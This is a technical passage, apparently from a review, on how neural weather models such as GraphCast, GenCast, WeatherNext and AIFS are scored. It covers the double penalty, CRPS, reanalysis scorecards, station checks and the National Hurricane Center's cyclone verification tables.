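The blurred forecast has half the error of the others, although 20 m/s at both sites never happens. The 800 in the second row is what meteorologists call the double penalty. A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong place is penalized 400 for the missing storm at B and another 400 for the false one at A, so it scores worse than a forecast with no storm.

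Averaging also causes errors when a user combines variables. If a cyclone is equally likely to pass north or south of a town, the wind there may blow at 20 m/s from the west or from the east. The mean of the west-east component is zero, so the forecast wind is calm, although a strong wind is certain. The *GenCast* preprint (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2023) reports this effect in GraphCast, whose wind speeds are well below the true ones on average.

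### Why the blur grows with lead time

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much blurring is optimal. Rescale a weather variable so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Let the forecast have standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ with what happens. The average squared error is then

1 + σ² − 2σρ

which is smallest at σ = ρ. A forecast with only half the correlation of a perfect one should show only half the natural variation. The gain from damping is tiny while the forecast is good. At ρ = 0.9, a forecast with realistic variation (σ = 1) has an error of 0.20 and the damped one has 0.19. At ρ = 0.5 the figures are 1.00 and 0.75, and a forecast of the long-term average every day also gets 1.00. Below that correlation, a realistic forecast scores worse than no forecast.

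Squared error over the globe splits into separate sums for long and short waves, so the same formula applies at each scale. Small features become unpredictable before large ones, so the damping starts with fine detail and spreads to larger patterns as lead time grows.

Subich and colleagues at Canada's environment ministry observed this smoothing while training a coarse version of GraphCast. For waves about 400 km long, the strength of the forecast waves closely followed their correlation with the truth. The network first smoothed these waves away, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. Smoothing at the longer lead times increased again when training moved from single steps to rollouts of up to three days. The loss then rewarded the mean of all possible outcomes over three days, which is blurrier than the mean for the next six hours.

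Deterministic models match the conditional mean only approximately at lead times beyond those used in training. Price and colleagues built a deterministic version of GenCast and trained it only on single 12-hour steps. Its forecasts are about equally blurred after one day and after fifteen, while the average of GenCast's ensemble keeps getting smoother. A deterministic model trained on longer sequences, such as GraphCast, comes closer to the conditional mean.

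It is possible to remove the reward for blurring and still produce a single forecast. The loss that Subich and colleagues propose is, for each wave scale k,

(√Pₖ(x) − √Pₖ(y))² + 2 · max(Pₖ(x), Pₖ(y)) · (1 − Cₖ)

where Pₖ is the variance at that scale in the forecast x or the truth y, and Cₖ is the correlation between them. Ordinary squared error has √(Pₖ(x) · Pₖ(y)) in place of the maximum, and a network can shrink that factor by damping the forecast. With the maximum, damping no longer helps. They retrained the published GraphCast with this loss in 26 GPU-days. Its forecasts keep realistic variation down to waves of about 160 km, compared with about 1,250 km for the original at five days. They are still single forecasts, though. In the storm example, such a model would commit itself to A or B and be wrong half the time.

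### A score for whole distributions

An ensemble can contain both outcomes, and it needs a score that gives credit for this. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less, and y is the value that occurs,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 for z at or above y and 0 below it. The score is therefore the squared gap between the forecast distribution and one that puts all its probability on the outcome. For an ensemble of M members x₁ … x_M, it equals

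(1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/2M²) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome. The second reduces the score for spread among the members. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same unit as the variable. With a single member, the second term is zero and CRPS is the absolute error. CRPS is a proper score, meaning its average is lowest when the forecast distribution is the true one.

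In the storm example, the blurred forecast gets a CRPS of 10 m/s at each site. The sharp guess is off by 0 or 20, so it also averages 10. An ensemble with the storm at A in one member and at B in the other has the values 10 and 30 at each site. Subtracting the second term of its CRPS, 5, from the first, 10, gives a score of 5. The best strategy is now to represent both possibilities instead of blurring them.

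However, scoring each site separately does not test whether the winds at the two sites can occur together. An ensemble with storms at both sites in one member and at neither in the other still has the values 10 and 30 at each site, so it also scores 5, although both its members are impossible. If the score is instead applied to the strongest wind at either site, which is always 30 in reality, the correct ensemble scores 0 and the impossible one 5. Price and colleagues test GenCast with such pooled scores over circles from 120 km to more than 3,800 km across. Pooling also reduces the double penalty, because a slightly misplaced storm still falls inside the circle.

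### Diffusion and GenCast

GenCast is also trained on squared error, but its forecasts are sharp because it generates each new state by diffusion. At each stage of noise removal, the network estimates the clean state from a noisy copy. When the copy is almost pure noise, the best estimate is the blurred mean. If a storm could hit either site A or site B, for example, the estimate has 20 m/s winds at both. The procedure moves only part of the way towards that estimate and keeps some of the noise. If the remaining noise makes the copy more likely to have come from a storm at A, the next estimate has more wind at A and less at B. By the last stage the storm is at only one site, and different starting noise can put it at the other.

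GenCast takes 20 of these stages for every 12-hour step. All but the last need two passes through the network, for a total of 39 per step and 1,170 for a 15-day forecast. The step length has to do with ERA5, which takes in observations in 12-hour windows. States from the same window differ less than states from neighbouring windows, and a 12-hour step always crosses from one window to the next. GenCast never trains on its own output.

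A coarser grid reduces the compute required. *ArchesWeatherGen* describes a model on a 1.5° grid that uses flow matching, a newer variant of diffusion, and needs about a twentieth of GenCast's training compute.

### Training directly on CRPS

The other route is to use CRPS as the loss. The network takes random numbers as an extra input, so it gives a different forecast each time. In training, it produces a few forecasts from the same starting state, and the loss compares this ensemble with the one outcome in the reanalysis.

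Training ensembles are small because each member takes up memory, and their small size distorts the ordinary CRPS. In the storm example, two members drawn at random from the correct distribution have the same value half the time, and their average score is 7.5 instead of 5. Training on that score would push the model towards too little spread. The fair CRPS corrects this by dividing the second sum by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M².

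In *AIFS-CRPS*, the paper presenting ECMWF's model of this kind, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) point out a flaw in the fair CRPS. If one of two ensemble members matches the outcome exactly, the other can take any value without penalty, even a wind of 300 m/s. Exact matches are more likely in the low-precision arithmetic used to speed up training. They therefore train on a blend of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS, which they call "almost fair".

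AIFS-CRPS draws separate noise for every point of its internal grid, and a small network converts the noise into adjustments to the scale and offset of the values inside each layer. WeatherNext 2, which *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price et al., 2025) describes under the name FGN (functional generative network), uses far less randomness. For each step it draws a single set of 32 random numbers, which adjusts every layer in the same way across the globe. Physics-based ensembles do something similar when they vary the parameters of their cloud and turbulence schemes. To represent uncertainty about the model itself, WeatherNext 2 also uses four separately trained networks, each supplying a quarter of the ensemble.

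The loss of WeatherNext 2 scores every location separately, so it doesn't penalize forecasts for putting storms at both A and B. But all the variation in 87 million output values has to come from the same 32 noise values. Alet and colleagues speculate that the easiest way to get every location right is then to learn how the locations vary together, though they stress that this isn't guaranteed. Pooled scores suggest that it mostly works, but the constraint may also be too restrictive. Some humidity forecasts show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh. During development, one of the four networks produced unstable forecasts, and the developers had to replace it.

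AIFS-CRPS had a different problem, a buildup of spurious fine detail over long rollouts. Like GraphCast, it predicts a change and adds it to the current state. To move a feature, the predicted change must cancel it exactly at its old position, and small errors leave traces of it behind. Lang and colleagues reduced the buildup by adding the change to a smoothed copy of the current state, so the network has to recreate the fine detail at every step. The ensemble still has too much spread for some variables outside the tropics. They attribute this to the starting states, which come from the IFS ensemble with perturbations sized for a physics-based model.

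Both CRPS models need only one network pass per six-hour step, or 60 for a 15-day forecast. The table compares computing requirements at about 0.25° resolution.

| Model | Passes per 15-day forecast | Time per forecast | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 1,170 | 8 minutes on one TPU | about 160 TPU-days |
| WeatherNext 2 | 60 | just under 1 minute on one TPU | about 1,960 TPU-days for four networks |
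| AIFS-CRPS | 60 | about 4 minutes on one GPU | about 900 GPU-days |

TPUs are Google's AI chips. The hardware differs between rows, and the time for AIFS-CRPS includes reading and writing files, so only large differences are meaningful. WeatherNext 2 is eight times faster than GenCast, rather than twenty, because its network is far larger. It took about twelve times as many TPU-days to train. CRPS training also makes it practical to train on rollouts, up to 8 steps for WeatherNext 2 and 12 for AIFS-CRPS, because diffusion would need dozens of network passes for every step.

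### Comparing a mean with a single run

A single physics-based run such as HRES gives one possible state of the atmosphere, with storms at full strength in specific places. A deterministic neural model gives something close to the average of many such states. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that comparing the two directly confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

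In the storm example, which model scores better depends on the metric. Suppose HRES guesses one of the sites at random and the neural model forecasts 20 m/s at both. Neither forecast contains any information about where the storm will go. The neural model has the lower average squared error, 200 against 400 for HRES. But if the models are tested on whether they forecast more than 25 m/s where the storm strikes, HRES succeeds half the time and the neural model never does.

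By the formula of Subich and colleagues, a forecast that damps optimally has an RMSE about 5% lower than one that keeps realistic variation when both have a correlation of 0.8, and 13% lower when both have a correlation of 0.5. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) calls the emphasis on RMSE arguably unfair for this reason, since physics-based models are not trained to minimise a loss. Smoothing does not account for the whole advantage, because Subich and colleagues note that GraphCast's developers checked their results against optimally blurred forecasts and still found real skill.

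Tests on extremes, by contrast, put forecasts of the mean at a disadvantage. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq et al., 2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the mean comes out too low on events selected because they turned out extreme. Such a shortfall is therefore poor evidence that a network cannot extrapolate, which is the central issue in the dispute over record-breaking weather. It is still a practical problem for anyone who has only that one forecast and needs to know how strong the wind could be.

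*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare single-valued forecasts by the information in them. For each model, all its past forecasts and their outcomes are used to fit the best probability distribution for each forecast value, requiring only that a higher forecast never gets a lower distribution. The CRPS of these distributions is the model's potential CRPS. In a simulation, the researchers issued the mean, median and 90% quantile of the same distribution as three separate forecasts. The mean had the lowest RMSE (7.58, against 7.75 and 12.46), the median had the lowest absolute error, and the quantile did best on a score designed for quantiles. All three had a potential CRPS of 3.52, because each can be converted into the others.

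In the storm example, the blurred forecast and the random guess both get a potential CRPS of 5, which correctly ranks them as equal. However, potential CRPS ignores any consistent error in strength, so a model that forecast every wind at half its true speed would not be penalized. It measures what a weather service could extract from a forecast after a statistical correction fitted in hindsight. CRPS applies directly to GenCast, WeatherNext 2 and the IFS ensemble, because they already issue sets of possible outcomes.

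## Scores against reanalysis

Most of the evidence for neural weather models comes from forecasts of past weather. Researchers train a network on one set of years, run it from many dates in a later year and compare each forecast with the reanalysis for the same hour. They compute a separate score for each combination of variable, height and lead time, such as temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up) three days ahead. A scorecard is a table of these scores, usually given as percentage differences from a baseline.

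### WeatherBench 2

*WeatherBench 2* provides a common version of this test, with public data and code. It uses 732 forecast start times, at midnight and noon UTC on every day of 2020. Before scoring, the code averages every forecast and the reference onto a 1.5° grid of 29,040 points. The headline variables are the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, temperature and wind at 850 hPa, humidity at 700 hPa, and near-surface temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall. The benchmark scores single forecasts by RMSE and ensembles by CRPS.

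Rainfall is an exception. Single forecasts of it are scored with SEEPS, which sorts each day into dry, light or heavy and penalizes forecasts of the wrong class. HRES scored best on SEEPS and the blurrier forecasts did worse, but the order was reversed on RMSE.

The benchmark scores most neural models against ERA5 but scores HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. HRES starts from that analysis, so if it were scored against ERA5, it would have an error before the forecast began. Each group can choose its own inputs, training data and resolution, so the benchmark compares whole forecasting systems, and a better score doesn't show which part of a system produced it.

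### From GraphCast to the models of 2026

In the first WeatherBench, from 2020, physics-based models were far ahead of neural ones. By 2023 GraphCast had a lower error than HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets, and GenCast later beat the IFS ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320, as Messori and colleagues recount. These percentages count every improvement, however small. The targets are also strongly correlated, since a model that forecasts the 500 hPa height well at three days will nearly always do so at three and a half. The 1,380 targets therefore amount to far fewer independent tests, although a lead on 90% of them is still unlikely to be luck.

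The lead has since grown. Google reports that WeatherNext 2 scores around 10–20% better than GenCast. Wessel and colleagues independently checked the models on 2022 near-surface temperatures over land, starting each one from the operational analysis. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% better than the IFS ensemble's, and GenCast's was 17% better. A standard statistical correction improved the IFS ensemble's CRPS by 14%, so a weather service could match more than half of WeatherNext 2's gain, and most of GenCast's, by correcting the forecasts it already had.

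*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's newest model, of the same name, has the best probabilistic scores so far for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Most of the paper's tests used a version trained on data up to the end of 2023 and scored on 2024. Google says the model also ranks first in live evaluations by the company Brightband. Google's user guide, *Benefits and limitations*, says more loosely that the model beats physics-based systems on "the majority of variables, lead times, and pressure levels".

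A count of wins also depends on which targets the evaluation includes. WeatherNext 3 forecasts one measure of sunlight at the surface much less well than its developers expected. They say that they don't issue that forecast and left it out of the evaluation.

### Starting states and the choice of truth

In early comparisons, the neural models started from ERA5, while HRES started from the operational analysis. ERA5 uses observations made up to nine hours after 00 and 12 UTC, but only three hours after 06 and 18 UTC. GraphCast's developers used this difference to estimate the benefit of the longer look-ahead. They found RMSE up to 5% lower for forecasts started at 00 and 12 UTC, which is enough to decide a close comparison.

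The simplest remedy is to start every model from the same analysis and use that analysis as the truth. Gneiting and colleagues did this with the operational analysis for near-surface temperature, wind and pressure. GraphCast beat HRES and Pangu-Weather on all three variables at all five lead times from one to ten days, so its lead doesn't depend on ERA5's extra observations. When Gneiting and colleagues instead compared HRES with GraphCast started from ERA5, the ranking was generally the same under either reference for wind and pressure, but depended on the reference for temperature.

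Fine-tuning on operational analyses complicates matters further. *WeatherBench 2* found very similar scores for the ERA5-started and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather for 2020. In *RealBench*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran seven neural models both ways for 2025, scoring each run against the matching analysis. The table gives two of their results, with height errors converted to metres.

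| Model | 500 hPa height, 3 days: from ERA5 (m) | From operational analysis (m) | 850 hPa temperature, 1 day: from ERA5 (K) | From operational analysis (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 13.3 | 12.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| FuXi | 13.4 | 12.8 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| AIFS | 13.7 | 12.8 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Stormer | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| GraphCast | 15.3 | 13.3 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Aurora | 16.8 | 12.6 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
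| Pangu-Weather | 18.0 | 17.4 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

In the height column, Aurora moves up to second place here from sixth, near the bottom, when tested from ERA5. This is probably because its developers released a separate version fine-tuned for operational analyses. GraphCast, which also has such a version, improves by 13%, while Pangu-Weather, which doesn't, improves by only 3%.

By contrast, all seven models have larger one-day temperature errors when started from the operational analysis than from ERA5, by 9% to 25%. The loss of ERA5's later observations may explain some of this, but probably not all, since GraphCast's developers measured an effect of 5%. The operational analysis also comes from a newer model on a finer grid than ERA5, so it contains detail that was rare in the networks' training data.

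ECMWF keeps changing the IFS, and the version it introduced on 12 May 2026 altered the analyses that WeatherNext 3 starts from. Rasp and colleagues had added the new version's experimental output from January to May to the training data of their live model. Such fine-tuning is good practice for a weather service, but the network also learns the quirks of one centre's analysis, and reproducing them improves its score when it is tested against that same analysis.

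### Averaging over the globe and the year

Each cell of the 1.5° grid is about 167 km across at the equator and averages roughly 225 points of the HRES grid. *WeatherBench 2* uses this grid so that coarse models do not score worse merely because of their resolution, and it reports that the relative differences between models are consistent across evaluation resolutions. The averaging also removes detail that a 9 km model adds, such as the wind in a narrow valley. WeatherNext 3 now forecasts surface variables at 0.1°, so these forecasts can be compared with HRES at full detail.

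To allow for the crowding of grid points near the poles, the code gives each row a weight in proportion to the area of its cells:

w = (sin θ_upper − sin θ_lower) / (the average of this difference over all rows)

where θ_upper and θ_lower are the latitudes of the cell's edges. The squared errors are multiplied by w before averaging. This is correct for a global mean, but the regions poleward of 60° make up only 13% of the Earth's surface, so a model can be poor over northern Scandinavia and Alaska and lose little. Many networks use similar weights in their training loss. Messori and colleagues suggest that this may be why neural models beat HRES on temperature extremes in the tropics and did worse at higher latitudes.

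Averaging over the year similarly gives rare events little weight. Suppose one model has an RMSE of 1.00 K on 99% of days and 3.0 K on the other 1%, which are heatwaves. A second model has an RMSE of 0.95 K on ordinary days and 4.0 K in heatwaves. Over the whole year, the first model's RMSE is 1.04 K and the second's is 1.03 K, so the second ranks higher even though its heatwave RMSE is a third larger.

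### Recalibrating every forecast in the same way

Gneiting and colleagues used their potential CRPS for the comparison above, in which every model started from the same analysis. It recalibrates each model's forecasts before scoring them, which removes the advantage that RMSE gives to networks trained on squared error. GraphCast's forecasts therefore contain more information about near-surface weather than those of HRES, even though blurring may explain some of GraphCast's advantage in RMSE.

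To test the measure in practice, they compared the potential CRPS of HRES with the actual CRPS of the IFS ensemble at each grid point. The two agreed closely, though the potential score was slightly too favourable at one day and too unfavourable at seven and ten days, when a real ensemble has information that a single run lacks.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues extended the method to extremes in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They keep only the part of the CRPS above a threshold t:

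∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The average includes days without extremes, so false alarms count against a model. A test restricted to days with an extreme would favour models that forecast extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

On 2020 data, the ranking of the models hardly changed as the threshold rose. For values above the local 99th percentile, FuXi was best in 28% of the combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%. The neural models are ahead overall, but HRES is still the best choice for forecasters in many places.

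Biegert and colleagues also fitted the correction for Pangu-Weather and HRES on 2018–2019 and applied it to 2020, so that the fit did not use the outcomes being forecast. The ranking of the two models at the 1st and 99th percentiles largely held. The correction fails for records because it can only return values that occurred in the fitting period. If that period is part of the historical archive, the corrected forecast from any model gives a new record zero probability.

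### Ensembles from successive forecasts

In *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) build ensembles from archived forecasts, without new model runs. Each ensemble combines nine forecasts of the same moment, started 12 hours apart. For a nominal five-day forecast, the lead times range from three to seven days. The researchers then compute the ensemble's CRPS against ERA5. The spread comes from differences among the nine forecasts, so no one has to choose how to perturb the starting state, and every model gets the same treatment.

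They applied this to forecasts from January to October 2018. As single forecasts, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both had a lower RMSE than HRES, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. As nine-member ensembles, all three were virtually tied on CRPS. Pangu-Weather had the lowest score for the 500 hPa height at many lead times, while GraphCast's members were too similar to one another.

The researchers suspected that training on long rollouts was the cause, and tested this on another network, the spherical Fourier neural operator. They trained it on single six-hour steps and then fine-tuned it on sequences of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 steps. Longer sequences substantially reduced the RMSE of single forecasts but improved the CRPS much less, because the spread among ensemble members collapsed.

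Versions with a larger latent grid, which compressed the input less in their first layer, gave more varied ensembles but not significantly better scores. The uncompressed version took 89 hours to train, compared with about 7 for the most compressed.

GraphCast beats HRES on potential CRPS, and the two are level when scored as lagged ensembles. The studies differ in year, variables and reference, but the methods also treat blurring differently. Potential CRPS ignores consistent damping, whereas a lagged ensemble of overly smooth forecasts has too little spread. Potential CRPS is the better guide for a weather service that will correct the forecasts statistically, while lagged ensembles are better for judging whether the raw model would make a good ensemble member.

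Half the members of a lagged ensemble start after the nominal starting time, so no one could issue such a forecast live. Gneiting and colleagues note that this makes the scores much too favourable compared with the real IFS ensemble. Brenowitz and colleagues also warn that the method may favour deterministic models over those that generate their own ensembles.

### What the scores leave out

All these scores treat each place, variable and lead time separately, so even the repaired ones don't check whether a forecast's wind and pressure fields are consistent with each other. Yearly averages also hide the days when a model fails badly. In the six-day forecasts for Europe in 2020 in *WeatherBench 2*, physics-based and neural models both failed around 19 March. Around 11 August the IFS did badly but the neural models did not, and on some other dates only the neural models failed.

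Scorecards measure lead time from the hour of the analysis, but forecasters receive the analysis later. According to Rasp and colleagues, the newest global analysis is between 6 and 12 hours old at any moment, so a forecast labelled 24 hours reaches only 12 to 18 hours beyond the time of use. WeatherNext 3's hourly updates improve its short-range forecasts, especially for rain, but a test with two fixed start times a day doesn't measure that improvement.

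The reference data can also be wrong. ERA5 rainfall often differs greatly from rain gauge and radar measurements, and *WeatherBench 2* calls its rainfall scores a placeholder until better data are available. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) reports an error in 2m temperature, which most scorecards include. A network trained on ERA5 can learn such errors and then score better against ERA5 for repeating them.

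## Checks against observations and use by weather services

Thermometers and rain gauges measure the weather without a forecast model, so comparing a neural model with them can expose errors that it shares with ERA5. For example, Pagano and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* that ERA5 is too dry over the United States.

*MAUSAM*, an assessment of the South Asian monsoon, scored neural forecasts of surface temperature and wind over India in 2022 against both ERA5 and 458 Indian weather stations. The average errors were 15–45% larger against the stations. Some of the difference comes from errors in ERA5, and some would remain even for a perfect forecast because a station measures conditions at one point, while a grid cell represents an average over an area.

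### A thermometer against a grid cell

A 0.25° forecast gives one temperature for an area about 28 km across, and a weather station in that area may stand in a valley well below the area's average height. Air cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so a station 300 m below the model's ground will typically be about 2 °C warmer than the correct value for the cell. In their station tests of WeatherNext 3, Rasp and colleagues corrected the gridded temperature forecasts for this difference and interpolated between the surrounding grid points. Using the nearest grid point gave worse results, especially for the coarser forecasts. Wind has no such simple correction, because the effect of a hill or a row of trees depends on the wind's direction. Wind measurements are also so noisy that the error is large from the first hours and grows comparatively little afterwards.

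Stations also cover the globe unevenly. The WeatherNext 3 developers had about 5,000 airport stations worldwide and roughly 15,000 others, most of them in Europe and North America. When they trained the model on these readings, its forecasts were strongly biased in the Andes, the Himalayas and parts of the high-latitude oceans, where stations were few. They greatly reduced the bias by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random places, with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's forecasts. Where stations are scarcest, the model therefore still learns from a physics-based product, and there are few real readings to check its forecasts against.

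### Where the ranking changed

Neural models that score well against ERA5 can lose their lead over physics-based models when forecasts are checked against station measurements. Dahl and colleagues (2026, reviewed by Messori and colleagues) compared 10 m wind forecasts with station measurements in California. The neural models were about as good as HRES and NOAA's global model, the GFS, and clearly worse than West-WRF, a regional physics-based model with a finer grid. Mountains and passes steer the wind in much of California, and a 28 km grid misses most of them.

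Rainfall forecasts can be checked against several reference datasets, which disagree with one another. Compared with earlier global ensembles, WeatherNext 3 lowered the CRPS of rain forecasts by up to 60% against a satellite product, up to 30% against US radar and up to 10% against rain gauges. The satellite product was one of its training targets, so that comparison is the least independent of the three. The gauge comparison used daily totals instead of six-hour ones. Rasp and colleagues stopped their evaluation at 4 mm in six hours because heavier rain was too rare to score reliably, so these gains are not evidence about floods.

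### Cyclone strength and storm records

For tropical cyclones, the reference built from observations is the best track. After a storm, forecasters review the measurements and settle on its position and maximum wind at six-hour intervals, and an international archive called IBTrACS collects the results. They use judgment and deliberately smooth the track. Its centre can lie 8 to 16 km from the known position of a hurricane's eye, according to the US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* for the 2025 season (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

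Measured accuracy for storm strength depends on the reference data, as Zhong and colleagues showed early on in *FuXi-Extreme* (2023). They compared HRES with the neural model FuXi and a version of FuXi sharpened by diffusion, counting only storms that all three had detected. They took the true strength from IBTrACS and, separately, from ERA5 by running ECMWF's storm tracker on the reanalysis. HRES was more accurate than both neural models against IBTrACS, but Messori and colleagues cite the study as a case in which the conclusion may reverse with ERA5 as the reference. ERA5 underestimates the strength of the strongest storms, as the researchers quoted in Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* stress, so a model with the same fault looks accurate when compared with it.

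In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report that AIFS underestimated tropical cyclone intensity by an average of almost 29 knots (15 m/s) in 2025. An error of that size would make a major hurricane of 100 knots appear as a weak one of 71. They attribute the error to the 0.25° grid, which is too coarse for a storm's inner core, and to deterministic training, which smooths the strongest winds.

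In Google's *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, Ferran Alet, one of the developers of Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, explains that the team trained the model on cyclone data alongside general weather because cyclones are so rare and intense. Besides the usual weather fields, the model predicts whether a storm exists, where its centre is, its maximum wind and how far its strong winds extend. It learned to predict these storm properties from almost 5,000 storms in IBTrACS. Because it predicts maximum wind directly, its forecast of a storm's strength doesn't have to come from the smoothed wind on a 28 km grid. The model also produces an ensemble using the CRPS method of WeatherNext 2, which removes the reward for blurring.

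ECMWF and the University of Cambridge left AIFS unchanged and trained a second, small system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict the error in AIFS's forecasts of storm strength. It uses the forecast winds, temperature and humidity around the storm. The correction reduced the bias for 2025 storms from almost −29 knots to about −2, and the average absolute error fell to around 11 knots, statistically the same as that of Google's model. In cases of rapid intensification, a gain of at least 30 knots within 24 hours, the error fell from about 70 knots to 23. When Maier-Gerber and colleagues published these results in August 2026, the correction was not yet running in real time.

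The ECMWF result suggests that the AIFS forecasts already contained much of the information about a storm's strength, even though the forecast winds didn't reflect it. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper on the cyclone model, reports good results even from a version on a 111 km grid. The developers call the reason an open question.

### Two seasons at the National Hurricane Center

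The National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind every six hours, up to 120 hours ahead. Most global models finish too late to be used in the forecast being prepared, so the center takes the previous run, which is 6 or 12 hours old, and shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength. It scores these shifted versions using the same set of forecasts for every model.

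The first table gives the average track error in kilometres for 2025, converted from nautical miles. "ECMWF" is the European physics-based model.

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: ECMWF | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 h | 58 | 49 | 70 | 51 | 51 | 65 |
| 48 h | 91 | 77 | 121 | 76 | 72 | 100 |
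| 72 h | 151 | 123 | 190 | 97 | 84 | 131 |
| 96 h | 211 | 207 | 234 | 144 | 105 | 185 |
| 120 h | 312 | 321 | 323 | 207 | 162 | 252 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's track error was 15–18% lower than the official forecast's from one to three days ahead, but the advantage was gone by day five. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind had no advantage on the first day, but its error was 27% lower at four days. This near reversal between the basins suggests that much of the detail is chance. The five-day figures come from 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, many of them made a few hours apart for the same storm. The comparison omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because the center had no DeepMind forecasts early in the season.

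The second table gives the average error in maximum wind, in knots. HAFS-A is one of NOAA's regional hurricane models, which solve the physical equations on a fine grid around the storm.

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: HAFS-A | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: HAFS-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 h | 9.3 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
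| 48 h | 13.1 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 12.6 |
| 72 h | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 96 h | 17.2 | 17.3 | 20.6 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 13.1 |
| 120 h | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 12.0 |

DeepMind's model matched the official forecast in the Atlantic, in a season whose storms were unusually hard to predict. In the eastern Pacific it was less accurate than the official forecast at every lead time and less accurate than HAFS-A beyond three days. Physics-based models can also forecast intensity poorly. ECMWF's had an error of 24.3 knots at two days in the Atlantic, compared with 22.9 knots for the center's baseline, a formula that uses only past storms and the storm's recent behaviour.

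In 2025, the first season in which the center used AI models in real time, forecasters could see DeepMind's forecasts while preparing their own. The official forecast therefore depends partly on the model it is compared with. Forecasters also have a reason not to follow every shift in the best model, because models can swing back and forth between runs and people planning an evacuation need a steady forecast. Lowry (2026) explains in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the center accepts a little more error in return for steadiness. In September 2026, for example, DeepMind's model had by far the lowest track errors for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii, but its early forecasts jumped around much more than the official ones.

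DeepMind's lead in track forecasting has widened in the 2026 season. Lowry reports preliminary figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, for all Atlantic storms and for eastern and central Pacific storms up to 6 September. DeepMind's track error was up to 30% below the official forecast's at five days. A year earlier, it had no advantage in the Atlantic at that lead time. On intensity, it matched the official forecast. HCCA, a weighted average of several models that corrects for their recent errors, did best.

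Google DeepMind reports that, for storms in 2023 and 2024, its model gained more than a day of lead time in track, strength and wind extent, so that its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In a rough check using 2025 figures, DeepMind's three-day track error in the Atlantic was 123 km and ECMWF's two-day error was 121 km, which agrees with the claim. The track gain was nearly two days at four days' lead in the eastern Pacific, but there was almost none at five days in the Atlantic. For intensity, the gain over HAFS-A was about a day at three days' lead and disappeared at longer lead times.

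These outside checks are not fully independent of the developers, because Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin are co-authors of the *Nature* paper. But the forecasts were archived before anyone knew the outcome, and anyone with the archive can recalculate the scores. The checks are therefore stronger evidence than a test on past storms, where developers can adjust a model after seeing its scores.

### What weather services run

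ECMWF ran AIFS as a public experiment four times a day from October 2023 and made it operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The ensemble version followed in July 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS beats the IFS on most surface and upper-air variables, with errors 5–15% lower up to 15 days ahead. It also predicts cyclone positions substantially better but tends to make the cyclones too weak. ECMWF still runs both models and, because it develops both, has less reason than an outside company to favour the neural one.

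NOAA's neural ensemble started in December 2025, and 2026 was its first hurricane season. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an outside comparison for Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October. The company HurriLab scored the models on a combination of track error and agreement among ensemble members. Google's models scored best, followed by the European and American neural ensembles, with both physics-based ensembles far behind. The comparison covers only one storm, and HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, is another co-author of Google's paper.

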